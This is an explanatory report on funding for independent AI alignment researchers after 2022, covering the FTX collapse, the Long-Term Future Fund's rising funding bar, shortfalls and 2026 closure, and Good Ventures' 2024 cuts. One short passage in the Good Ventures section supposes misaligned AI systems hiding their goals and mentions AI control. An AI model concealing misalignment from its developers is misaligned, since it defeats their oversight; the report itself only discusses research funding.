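# Funding squeezes on independent alignment researchers after 2022

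## Who are independent alignment researchers, and who pays them?

Independent alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, but receive no salary from an AI company, a university or a research institute. Many live on small grants, and others on savings or other work. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes policy and governance, and most funding statistics cover the wider field.

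Grants became harder to get from late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a large new funder collapsed with it. The main fund for individuals ran short of money in 2023 and closed in 2026, and a major foundation stopped funding several areas in 2024. Over the same years, many researchers with institutional salaries moved towards experiments on current AI models. The independents' mix of topics may have converged with theirs or diverged from it. Whether either happened, and whether money played a part, is harder to establish than the size of the budgets.

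### Two kinds of alignment work

Prosaic alignment assumes that advanced AI will resemble today's machine-learning systems, and consists mostly of experiments on existing models. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on sixteen months of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), describes an example. In February 2023 the fund gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 for six months of research on decision transformers, which are networks built like language models but trained to choose actions instead of words. Bloom was looking for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out an identifiable step of a network's computation, and he had already found some in a model trained on a simple simulated environment. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, thought this might be a first step towards finding the part of a system that pursues a goal and pointing it at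 a different goal. He added that researchers would need to understand much more about how these networks work before they could do that.

Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on mathematics or conceptual analysis. It includes agent foundations, the study of what agency, goals and reasoning are. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, is trying to build a mathematical account of intelligent agents from learning theory, which studies what a system can infer from data and how quickly. The fund gave her $100,000 in April 2023 to cover half of her stipend for two years. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who assessed the grant, wrote that he had engaged little with the central mathematics and had found nobody else who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He guessed that such work would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine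 intelligence works, and so help other researchers choose between approaches.

The two labels describe projects better than people. For example, Alexander Turner won approval for $220,000 to spend a year both on shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values, and on experiments on the insides of trained networks.

### Salaries, small grants and no income

An institutional researcher draws a salary from an AI company, a university or a non-profit institute such as Redwood Research or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture had between 5 and 40 people each and together cost about $32 million a year. These are rough figures from early in the period. Philanthropists pay for much of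 the work at the non-profits and for some university groups, but the employer applies for the grants, so a rejection affects the employer's budget before it affects any researcher's income.

Grantees apply as individuals for a stipend, which typically lasts a few months to a year, and must apply again when it runs out. McAleese describes the usual path as a training programme such as AI Safety Camp or SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, followed by an application to a fund like the LTFF to continue independently. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for six months of work on formal alignment and agent foundations, while John Wentworth received $180,000 for a year on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will settle on many of the same high-level concepts. Habryka's rule of thumb was 30 per cent below industry pay. He also thought self-employed people needed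 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, because they buy their own health insurance and pay their own payroll taxes.

Other people do alignment research with no research income at all. The LTFF accepted 37.4 per cent of the applications it received between January 2022 and April 2023, counting those it rejected without a full evaluation in the total. Some of the unsuccessful applicants presumably continued their research alongside a job or on savings, but they can't be counted from a grant database, which lists only successful applications.

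These groups are easy to confuse, especially in a small fund's list of grants. The LTFF's list covers more than independent researchers. It includes $64,000 to free Daniel Herrmann from teaching during a PhD on embedded agency (the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about), $1,000 for Amrita Nair to spend three months building technical skills, and grants for forecasting tournaments and biosecurity projects. Kosoy is a borderline case, since MIRI paid the other half of her stipend.

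Researchers don't always choose to be independent. Larsen expected that Bloom, if he found no other funding, would look for a job as a research engineer at a safety organisation. He encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs anyway, because he thought people generally got more done inside an organisation. But competition was so stiff that Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen was glad to pay him to work alone. When a grant like that disappears, its holder can carry on unpaid, try changing topic while staying independent, take a job, or leave the field. A cut in small grants can therefore reduce the number of independent researchers even if nobody changes their mind about what to study.

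### From donor to individual

The money for small grants often came originally from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, and from his software company Asana. They give through the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, investigated possible grants and recommended them to the foundation. One recipient was EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and was named after effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

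Good Ventures' records include one such transfer, in which Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to EA Funds totalling $3,150,000. Of this, $150,000 was for running costs, and EA Funds was to pass on the rest through the LTFF and a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. The LTFF's managers then chose which people to fund. Funding can therefore stop at any stage. Tuna and Moskovitz can stop funding a whole field, Open Philanthropy can drop an organisation, and a fund manager can decline to fund one person's six months of work.

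Most LTFF managers made grants part-time while doing research or running their own organisations. They scored applications and approved those above a minimum score, the funding bar, which rises when money is short. Marginal grants are those just above or just below the bar, so they are the first to be cut when the budget shrinks or funded when it grows.

The LTFF was the best-known small grantmaker in the field. Small grantmakers take applications from individuals and usually give tens of thousands of dollars. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) put the LTFF's range at $5,000 to $200,000. EA Funds counted more than 820 LTFF grants from 2017 until the fund closed in 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing managers said they most wanted to preserve a well-known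 place where people with promising early-stage projects could apply at any time without an introduction.

In 2023 McAleese compared how much the two funders gave to AI safety in the previous year. The last row of the table comes from his fuller overview and covers every year he had data for.

| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants, 2022 | 53 | 135 |
| Median grant, 2022 | $239,000 | $19,000 |
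| Average grant, 2022 | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
| Total, 2022 | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Median grant, all years | $257,000 | $25,000 |

The smaller fund made two and a half times as many grants with about a fourteenth of the money. The medians for all years differ from those for 2022, but their ratio is similar, at roughly ten to one compared with twelve or thirteen to one, so 2022 was not unusual in that respect. Figures from Bergal and colleagues also support the LTFF average. They reported 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out over the sixteen months they covered, or about $37,000 a grant, though that includes work outside AI safety.

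A single year's total can mislead because Open Philanthropy often committed several years of money at once, as when it gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021. Its typical grant also went to an organisation and might pay several people. The comparison shows which funder was used to requests of around $30,000, but not that anyone on Open Philanthropy's money lived better than an LTFF grantee. Open Philanthropy supported some individuals, especially those changing careers, but most of its money went elsewhere.

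McAleese suggested that the pattern arises because checking an application takes about the same effort whatever the sum, and because grantmakers can more easily trust a well-known organisation. By this reasoning, it might be easier for Redwood Research to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than for an individual to get $10,000 from the LTFF. This explanation seems right for strangers but less convincing for individuals whom grantmakers already know. Turner had received LTFF money in 2020, 2021 and 2022 before the fund approved his $220,000, and Habryka backed him again despite disagreeing quite strongly with his research direction, because the quality of Turner's earlier work had impressed him. Reputation may matter more than whether the applicant is a person or an institution.

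### How independent was the small fund?

Open Philanthropy and the LTFF were only partly separate sources of money. EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* page lists Open Philanthropy as its largest institutional donor. McAleese, citing EA Funds' figures, put Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding at about 40 per cent, with about 50 per cent from direct donations and the rest from other institutions. Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share at about 45 per cent. More than half of the money came from elsewhere on either figure, but losing Open Philanthropy's share would still force the LTFF to turn people away.

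The Long-Term Future Fund's reliance on large institutions was fairly recent. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, the payout report for December 2021, Bergal explained that the fund had applied to them in the second half of that year because its giving had grown and it wanted to be sure it could make every grant that met its standard. It received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn.

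The two organisations also shared people, as EA Funds described in August 2023. Asya Bergal had chaired the LTFF since February 2021 and worked at Open Philanthropy since April of that year. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity. Open Philanthropy had also covered EA Funds' entire operating budget over the previous year.

EA Funds said in its defence that Open Philanthropy attached few restrictions to its grants and, as an organisation, saw little of what the funds did. That may well be true, but some fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or the responsible grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought necessary. Open Philanthropy could therefore influence the funds without giving them instructions, and applicants who approached both funders may not have received fully independent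 judgements.

Both sides decided to separate. Bergal would step down as chair, and for six months Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a match, giving two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund. One aim was to make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on a single funder. The separation came just as the LTFF was running short of money.

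### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field had another very large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February and got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, describes what followed. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. McAleese estimated that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August, more than six times what the LTFF spent on AI safety in all of 2022, though he warned that some of those grants may never have been paid in full. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned the same day, saying that they would probably be unable to honour their commitments. Some researchers lost money they had counted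 on, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from the fund's grantees in areas it already supported, including AI risk, and judged them against a bar that it expected to raise. It records $753,162 for the career transitions of individual grantees, a sum that excludes its grants to organisations and includes money for people outside alignment research. The larger loss was the spending that people had expected in 2023 and after, which no emergency programme could replace. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so any change in research topics from that winter on has at least two possible causes.

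## How short of money was the Long-Term Future Fund from 2022 to its closure in 2026?

FTX's collapse affected the LTFF's applicants before the fund itself ran short of money. At the end of 2022, the managers raised the funding bar because the whole field had less money, and each grant had to compare well with other uses of that money. The fund's own lack of money became the main problem in 2023, when applications kept rising while donations fell.

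### How an application passed or failed

Each application to the Long-Term Future Fund went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund told donors in August 2023 that an application passed if its average score was above the bar. For example, if the investigator gave 3 and a colleague gave 1.5, the average of 2.25 would pass a bar of 2.0 but fail one of 2.5.

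The scores were rough because managers mainly tried to judge whether a project would clear the bar, and they took less care over the number when the answer was obvious. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a disagreement over a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for the AI safety field. The principal investigator strongly favoured the grant, but two other managers who had examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar, and it passed only after a vote. The fund generally leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that it would find more of the rare big successes this way than by requiring consensus.

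The fund's bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Caleb Parikh, who worked at the fund, estimated the cost of each bar by ranking six months of applications by average score and adding up the cost of funding every application above it. The first three rows of the table come from his estimates, and the last two come from Zhang and colleagues, who described how the bar moved but gave no numbers.

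| Period | Funding bar | Six-month budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | about $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | about $5 million |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | between $1 million and $5 million |
| About September 2023 | peak (no figure) | no figure |
| Time of the 2024 payout report | about the early-2023 level, so near 2.5 | no figure |

Half a point could matter a great deal. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, thought a typical application from a capable recent graduate with an uninspiring proposal would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5.

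The budgets assume applications like those of 2023. The top row shows that keeping the bar at 2.0 would have cost $7.5 million over six months. The fund had never spent that much in half a year, even when the bar was 2.0, because fewer projects had cleared it. By 2023 it had more applicants and, in the managers' opinion, better ones, so some of the shortage came from growth in demand.

### More applicants and fewer donations

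The LTFF spent only $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. EA Funds put its 2022 grants at about $10 million, while Zhang, who signs his posts as Linch, put them at $12 million (Linch, 2023). The lower figure fits better with the $12.16 million that Bergal and colleagues reported for sixteen months, four of them in 2023.

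Applications also grew, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Meanwhile, donations fell. Linch attributed much of the decline to the FTX crash and some of it to a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. The crash also left other organisations in the field competing for the same donors. By mid-2023, EA Funds expected only about $120,000 a month from the public.

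On 3 July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,870 in reserve. That would cover roughly one month's grants, since the fund was spending about $1 million a month to keep its funding bar at 2.5. It hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

Bergal and colleagues estimate that the managers would have rejected 28 per cent of the grants they made earlier in 2022 if they had applied the bar of late 2022. The figure is approximate because it assumes consistent scoring over time, and a manager working with a bar of 2.0 had little reason to distinguish carefully between a 2.4 and a 2.6. The fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that cleared the new bar. If scores in 2023 followed the same pattern as in 2022, the two steps together would have let only about 43 of every 100 earlier grants go ahead immediately. Bergal expected to make several of the delayed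 grants after the fundraising round.

A commenter on the payout report had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know about the hold, and asked whether the Long-Term Future Fund had told the people affected. Another person had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without an answer, although the fund's median response time up to April 2023 had been 29 days. The fund apologised for the delay and the missed emails. These are only two cases, and the second may have had nothing to do with the hold, but both applicants were trying to plan without knowing whether the fund was short of money, slow or uninterested.

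### The gap in 2023

Linch estimated that making every grant above the 2.5 bar would cost about $1 million a month, or $6 million over the following six months. He thought that LTFF donors should also pay $200,000 towards EA Funds' running costs, which brought the total to $6.2 million. Past trends suggested that individuals would give about $700,000, which Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match would raise to $2.1 million. That left a shortfall of $4.1 million, about two-thirds of what the fund wanted to spend.

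The match would add $2 for every $1 donated, up to a limit of $3.5 million. Donations that the fund already expected would use $1.4 million of the match, and another $1.05 million from donors would use the remaining $2.1 million. That $1.05 million and its match would cover $3.15 million of the gap, and donors would have to give the last $950,000 unmatched. Zhang therefore asked donors for $2 million on top of the donations already expected.

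EA Funds estimated the shortfall at $3.84 million when it announced the match, leaving out running costs, and calculated that $1.27 million in extra donations would fill it. This was too optimistic, because it relied on nearly $4 million of matching money when Open Philanthropy had offered at most $3.5 million. Within that limit, donors would have had to add almost $1.8 million.

Both shortfall figures were estimates of the cost of grants the managers would have liked to make, not of money the fund had promised to anyone. A lower bar for funding would have made the shortfall larger. The estimates also appeared in appeals for donations, whose writers had a reason to emphasise the need.

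Even so, the managers' accounts of individual applications suggest a real shortage. Lawrence Chan, who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the LTFF was on course to fund far fewer. Oliver Habryka said the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of those grants were for people who had started research in the SERI MATS training programme and needed money soon to continue. His judgement is somewhat more credible because he had reservations about the LTFF and hadn't been publicly raising money for it. He was also unsure that it could use more than about $2 million well, so by his estimate the most valuable part of the funding gap was perhaps half of the total.

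### How far the money came back

Donors responded quickly, and by 13 September 2023 the LTFF had about $1.1 million in the bank or in very credible promises, which the match would raise to $3.3 million. Linch no longer thought the fund would be very short of money over the next six months, though he still thought it could make good use of more. Over those six months, $3.3 million would pay for $550,000 of grants a month, just over half of what the fund had wanted to spend.

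EA Funds reported on 21 December that donors had given enough to claim the full match, about six weeks before it was due to end. Each matched dollar brought two more, so reaching the $3.5 million ceiling required at least $1.75 million from other donors. That made a total of at least $5.25 million, about 85 per cent of the original $6.2 million target. Donors to the LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, had by then unlocked only $1.3 million of an identical offer, so a general rise in giving doesn't fully explain the LTFF's recovery.

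Some of the matching money probably came at the expense of other projects in the field. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that it would otherwise probably have gone to the organisation's other grants for the long-term future. She also cautioned donors against reading the match as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy refused to match gifts from very large funders because it didn't want the LTFF to replace one dominant donor with another.

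The managers lowered the funding bar as the money arrived. Zhang and colleagues said the bar had peaked around September 2023 and had since returned to about its early 2023 level. Projects that the fund had narrowly rejected the previous autumn would now narrowly pass. Lowering the bar reversed the increases caused by the fund's own cash shortage, but not the earlier increase from 2.0 to 2.5, which the managers had made because money was scarce across the field.

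The fund's two payout reports make it possible to compare the sixteen months to April 2023 with the eleven months that followed.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid per month | about $760,000 | about $490,000 |
| Grants per month | about 20 | about 13 |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
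| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, full evaluations only | 50.0% | 23.7% |

Monthly spending fell by a little over a third. The average grant stayed almost the same size, so the fund saved money by supporting fewer projects. The acceptance rate fell by about half, more than the number of grants did, because the fund was also deciding more applications each month. The rate dropped just as steeply among applications that were good enough for a full evaluation, so a wave of unsuitable applicants after ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation.

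The comparison understates the change from early 2022 because the first period already includes several months at the higher bar. The managers had also approved $6.29 million in the second period but had not yet paid all of it out. Even at its reduced pace in 2023, the fund was spending about four times as much a year as in 2020.

### The years after March 2024

EA Funds doesn't appear to have published comparable acceptance rates for the period after March 2024, but its lifetime total for the LTFF, just under $35 million, sets a ceiling on later spending. Subtracting the totals for the two periods in the table leaves about $17.5 million. Subtracting the $1.4 million spent in 2020 and a further $1.65 million awarded in early 2021 leaves about $14.4 million, or roughly $510,000 for each month from April 2024 to the closure. The real figure must be lower, because the $14.4 million also covers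 the fund's first three years and the rest of 2021. If the lifetime total omits grants that recipients asked to keep private, the ceiling for public grants rises to about $580,000 a month. In either case, the LTFF almost certainly never returned to the $1 million a month of spring 2023.

That doesn't establish a continuing shortage, because managers may have had less time or fewer applications may have passed. The fund did keep asking for money. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, its later list of lightly fictionalised decisions, told donors that extra funding would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality than those the fund had narrowly rejected. But any fund with a quality bar can say that, however high or low the bar is.

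EA Funds also announced that it would process no new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025, and that it wouldn't handle requests submitted after 9 May until August at the earliest. Someone who applied on 10 May would therefore wait almost twelve weeks before the fund began work on their application, although EA Funds tried to finish urgent and promising cases before the pause. The announcement applied to EA Funds as a whole and made no exception for the LTFF, one of its four funds. The Animal Welfare Fund also described it as EA Funds' pause, and reported making fewer grants that quarter before returning to full volume.

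The delay would have affected any researcher whose stipend ended in June, but its cause was administrative. EA Funds was moving out of Effective Ventures, a charity that was winding down, and into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups for the effective altruism movement. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* set 1 July 2025 as the target date for the move. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) says that EA Funds aimed to make a larger total of grants the following year and had been reviewing its systems so that it could handle more of them. The accounts don't separate the LTFF from its sister funds, but they give no sign that EA Funds stopped because it had run out of money.

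### Why the fund closed

EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026) and launched a successor the same day. Parikh, who by then led the LTFF, explained the decision in his own name and said the other managers might disagree with parts of it.

He and his colleagues had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together. It will distribute most of the LTFF's remaining money. Parikh also doubted that AI safety most needed more hours of evaluation. He thought the field was worse at noticing important ideas that others had overlooked, and that people developed this ability by doing research or running organisations. The LTFF had relied on part-time managers for that reason. But small grants take a lot of processing, and CEA's grantmaking worked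 best with full-time staff.

The legal difficulties bear more directly on independent researchers. EA Funds said that many of the grants its managers were most excited about had also created the most legal risk for CEA. Parikh's examples included grants to individuals, for-profit companies, and work close to policy and advocacy. Such grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and over the years he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit CEA's operations. An individual could therefore miss out on a grant even when the fund had the money. How often this happened is unknown, but Parikh said that CEA could comfortably handle most of what the LTFF funded.

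He also argued that the LTFF was less necessary than before. Few others made AI safety grants when it began in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. Employees of AI companies were also expected to give away billions of dollars. The managers could have given the fund's name to a new team, but Parikh thought its reputation depended on the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

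The accounts support the departing manager's description of the closure as a choice, though he had some incentive to describe it that way. Donors' money had not run out, as the LTFF had about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023 and enough for at least six months at any pace it is likely to have kept since early 2024. Under the plan for the balance, the fund wouldn't have to lower its bar much to spend the money, which Parikh saw as an advantage. In 2023 the concern would have been having too little to spend. Weak fundraising may still have limited the LTFF's size in its last years, since EA Funds modelled the successor on the Animal Welfare Fund, which had raised significant sums after its head went full-time.

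### What applicants lost and gained

The Transformative AI Fund started with about a quarter of the LTFF's balance. EA Funds put this share at $0.9 million and rounded it to $1 million in the launch announcement. That would pay for about 26 grants of the LTFF's average size in 2023–24. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time and is hiring an assistant. Parikh is an adviser. The fund hopes to raise several times its seed grant.

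Individuals can still apply at any time. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The LTFF's median AI safety grant in 2022, $19,000, falls within that range, but its smallest grants were below it. In 2023, for example, the LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical safety project, which led to a published paper and a benchmark for how well models follow instructions.

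The LTFF could pay for anything that might improve the long-term future, while its successor concentrates on technical AI safety and AI governance. That should help alignment researchers, who no longer have to compete with most biosecurity projects. But EA Funds argues in its announcement that AI safety already has many ways of training people and too few organisations that can hire them. It expects a great deal of new money and wants more organisations to exist before that money arrives. A researcher who wants a second or third year of stipend to continue working alone is eligible, but may find it harder to make a case than someone who plans to start a group.

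The new team also warned that its replies would be slow for the first few months. Existing LTFF applicants were still considered for the old fund's money, and those who had agreed to share their applications didn't need to reapply to Lightcone Commons.

Not all of the LTFF's donors will automatically move to its successor. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, had used the LTFF since 2023 as one of two routes for money from its own fund against global catastrophes, as it explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Its page *Effective Altruism Funds* describes the successor as having a similar remit but a different team, which Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated.

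## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and did it reach alignment researchers?

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, announced that it would stop funding several areas, though technical AI safety as a whole wasn't one of them. The clearest case of an organization with close ties to alignment research losing funding was Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the online forum LessWrong. None of the people who described the funding withdrawal in detail named an alignment researcher who had lost a personal grant because of it.

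### What the foundation announced

Good Ventures said it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It would keep every programme going and generally planned to give more in the areas where it remained. By default, it wouldn't take on new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees most directly affected, and said the decision was not a judgement on the value of their work.

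Good Ventures attributed the cuts to a shortage of attention. It had expanded quickly, and each new area took more of its leaders' time than they had planned. They now wanted fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly. This explanation is plausible for a foundation that described itself as having no full-time staff. Tuna and Moskovitz could leave the research to advisers, but they still had to decide what they were willing to support.

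Good Ventures gave $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023. Five per cent of that, about $29 million, is a reasonable upper limit on the yearly funding it withdrew across all causes, from farm animals to pandemics. The LTFF was paying out a little under $6 million a year, so a cut that was small relative to the foundation's total giving could still be very large for people in a single niche.

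Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), relayed the news on 14 June in *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and stressed that Good Ventures had made the decision. He also warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant likely to take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. The 5 per cent figure covers only work that Good Ventures had been funding, not grants that Open Philanthropy might have proposed later and now would not.

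### Which areas lost support

Neither Good Ventures nor Berger published a list of what Good Ventures stopped funding. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, an area his staff had hoped to enter but had no programme in. In the comments on his post, one person added wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Another said the overall farm animal budget wouldn't shrink, and that some of the areas Good Ventures was leaving or declining to enter were related to AI.

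Some of the limits on AI funding were political. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team said that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The limits were unclear, and he thought they might change.

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy updated the announcement, confirming some of the affected areas and at least partly reopening them. The table shows who identified each area and its status at that point.

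| Area | Who identified it | Good Ventures' position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger, June 2024 | Open to funding it |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy | Muehlhauser, late 2024 | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Macrostrategy and futurism (large questions about humanity's long-term course) | Open Philanthropy, October 2025 | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Wild animal and invertebrate welfare | A commenter; Moskovitz discussed insects | No change announced |
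| "Rationality community building" | Habryka, 2024 | No change announced |

Open Philanthropy didn't consider the update a large change, because it could already send many such projects to other donors.

Two of these areas are close to alignment research. Habryka argued that work on digital minds bore directly on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they have the wrong goals. Another commenter gave the example of developers paying AI systems to reveal that they were misaligned, which would require knowing what the systems wanted. A sceptic replied that an AI would suspect a trick, because faking the offer would be easier for developers than making it honestly. Anyone who wanted to study this between June 2024 and October 2025 would probably have needed a different funder.

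Macrostrategy overlaps with theoretical alignment more loosely. Habryka listed it with decision theory, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, as areas and organisations whose funding had helped attract other wealthy donors to the field. He was describing the value of past grants, not the areas Good Ventures had cut, and he said he didn't know all the affected areas. Nothing he wrote establishes that Good Ventures stopped funding agent foundations.

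### Lightcone's loss

Independent researchers can publish on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, without an employer or a journal. Lightcone runs both sites and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Lightcone is also at the centre of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better, many of whom worry about AI. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, made the case for it in a 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

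He claimed that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. He had an interest in making the claim, but some of his examples are persuasive. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, published a guide to the research agenda of Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said the guide was probably a major reason he came to work on that agenda.

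According to Habryka, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone. Open Philanthropy couldn't use Good Ventures' money for a project that involved almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of the project and there was a strong case for funding the rest. He found the exact limits unclear but said Lightcone was well outside them.

The amounts are harder to attribute. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, but Habryka dated that change to 2023, before the announcement. FTX's collapse was a large part of the reason. Lightcone returned about half of the money it had received from the FTX Future Fund and spent another 15 per cent of it on legal fees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept supporting Lightcone, but half of its future grants to Lightcone would go towards repaying help with the FTX settlement,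 up to $1.29 million.

Habryka's very rough estimate was that these changes left Lightcone with a sixth of its 2022 funding. He treated its three main funders as equal, so Open Philanthropy's share would have been about $2.7 million a year if the total was $8 million. The equal split and the total are both guesses, so this figure only indicates the scale. At the time of the appeal, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to need $3 million over the next twelve months. LessWrong alone cost more than $1 million a year, and Habryka estimated that advertising on the site would bring in only $40,000.

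Open Philanthropy had withdrawn some funding before Good Ventures did. Habryka said that about fourteen months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy had refused to fund any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. He had the strong impression that its staff considered the others a waste of time and money. So Moskovitz's concerns can't explain all of the funding Lightcone lost.

They do seem to explain the loss of support for LessWrong, which Open Philanthropy's research had rated highly. In 2020 it asked people whose work it valued what had helped them, and weighted their answers by the impact it expected them to have. LessWrong cost about $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for CEA and its forum. Habryka, who reported the figures, acknowledged that they were only one of many inputs into grant decisions.

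Alignment researchers risked seeing a shared resource shrink or close. When Habryka wrote the appeal, Lightcone was supporting six people at Lighthaven long-term, including John Wentworth, the theoretical researcher and LTFF grantee. Habryka didn't report that any of them had lost income or space. Individual donors, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each, had helped keep Lightcone going through 2023. Lightcone survived, and Moskovitz is among the funders of its 2026 platform, Lightcone Commons.

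The restriction on community building wouldn't obviously apply to someone who worked alone on mathematics and ran no events or websites. Open Philanthropy might still have hesitated to fund someone with strong ties to the rationalists, since its staff knew Good Ventures was trying to distance itself from them. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because a rejected applicant may never learn the reason.

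### Grants passed on by others

The foundation's attitude to intermediaries like the LTFF also matters to independent researchers. One commenter suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent grantmaker and say that it did not control the grantmaker's choices. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had convinced him that it was naive because people would still hold him responsible.

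Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where many residents disliked him because they thought he had supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed him. A public clarification did little to change people's minds. An experience like this gives a donor a reason to limit what intermediaries can do, especially if they make hundreds of small grants to people the donor has never met.

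There is some evidence that an intermediary was harmed, though again by an earlier decision. Habryka built Lightspeed Grants to let more donors distribute money in the field, but largely stopped working on it, in part because Open Philanthropy wouldn't pay for development. He thought Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from diversifying the field's funding. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that this might have happened and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Neither Good Ventures nor Berger mentioned the LTFF in the announcement, and Open Philanthropy had begun separating from the LTFF the year before.

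Other donors could in principle replace Good Ventures, but people disagreed about how much those donors were giving through Open Philanthropy. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog rejected the figure, particularly for his own team. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that other donors provided about 15 per cent of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Habryka's figure was too high on a simple count, but he was counting only money that wouldn't have gone to the same projects anyway, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

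According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), other donors were contributing more than $200 million of a total of over $1 billion by 2025. These donors have their own priorities. The first joint fund, for example, raised $104 million to fight lead poisoning, and that money does not support agent foundations research. Berger warned against treating the money as interchangeable.

### Was reputation the reason?

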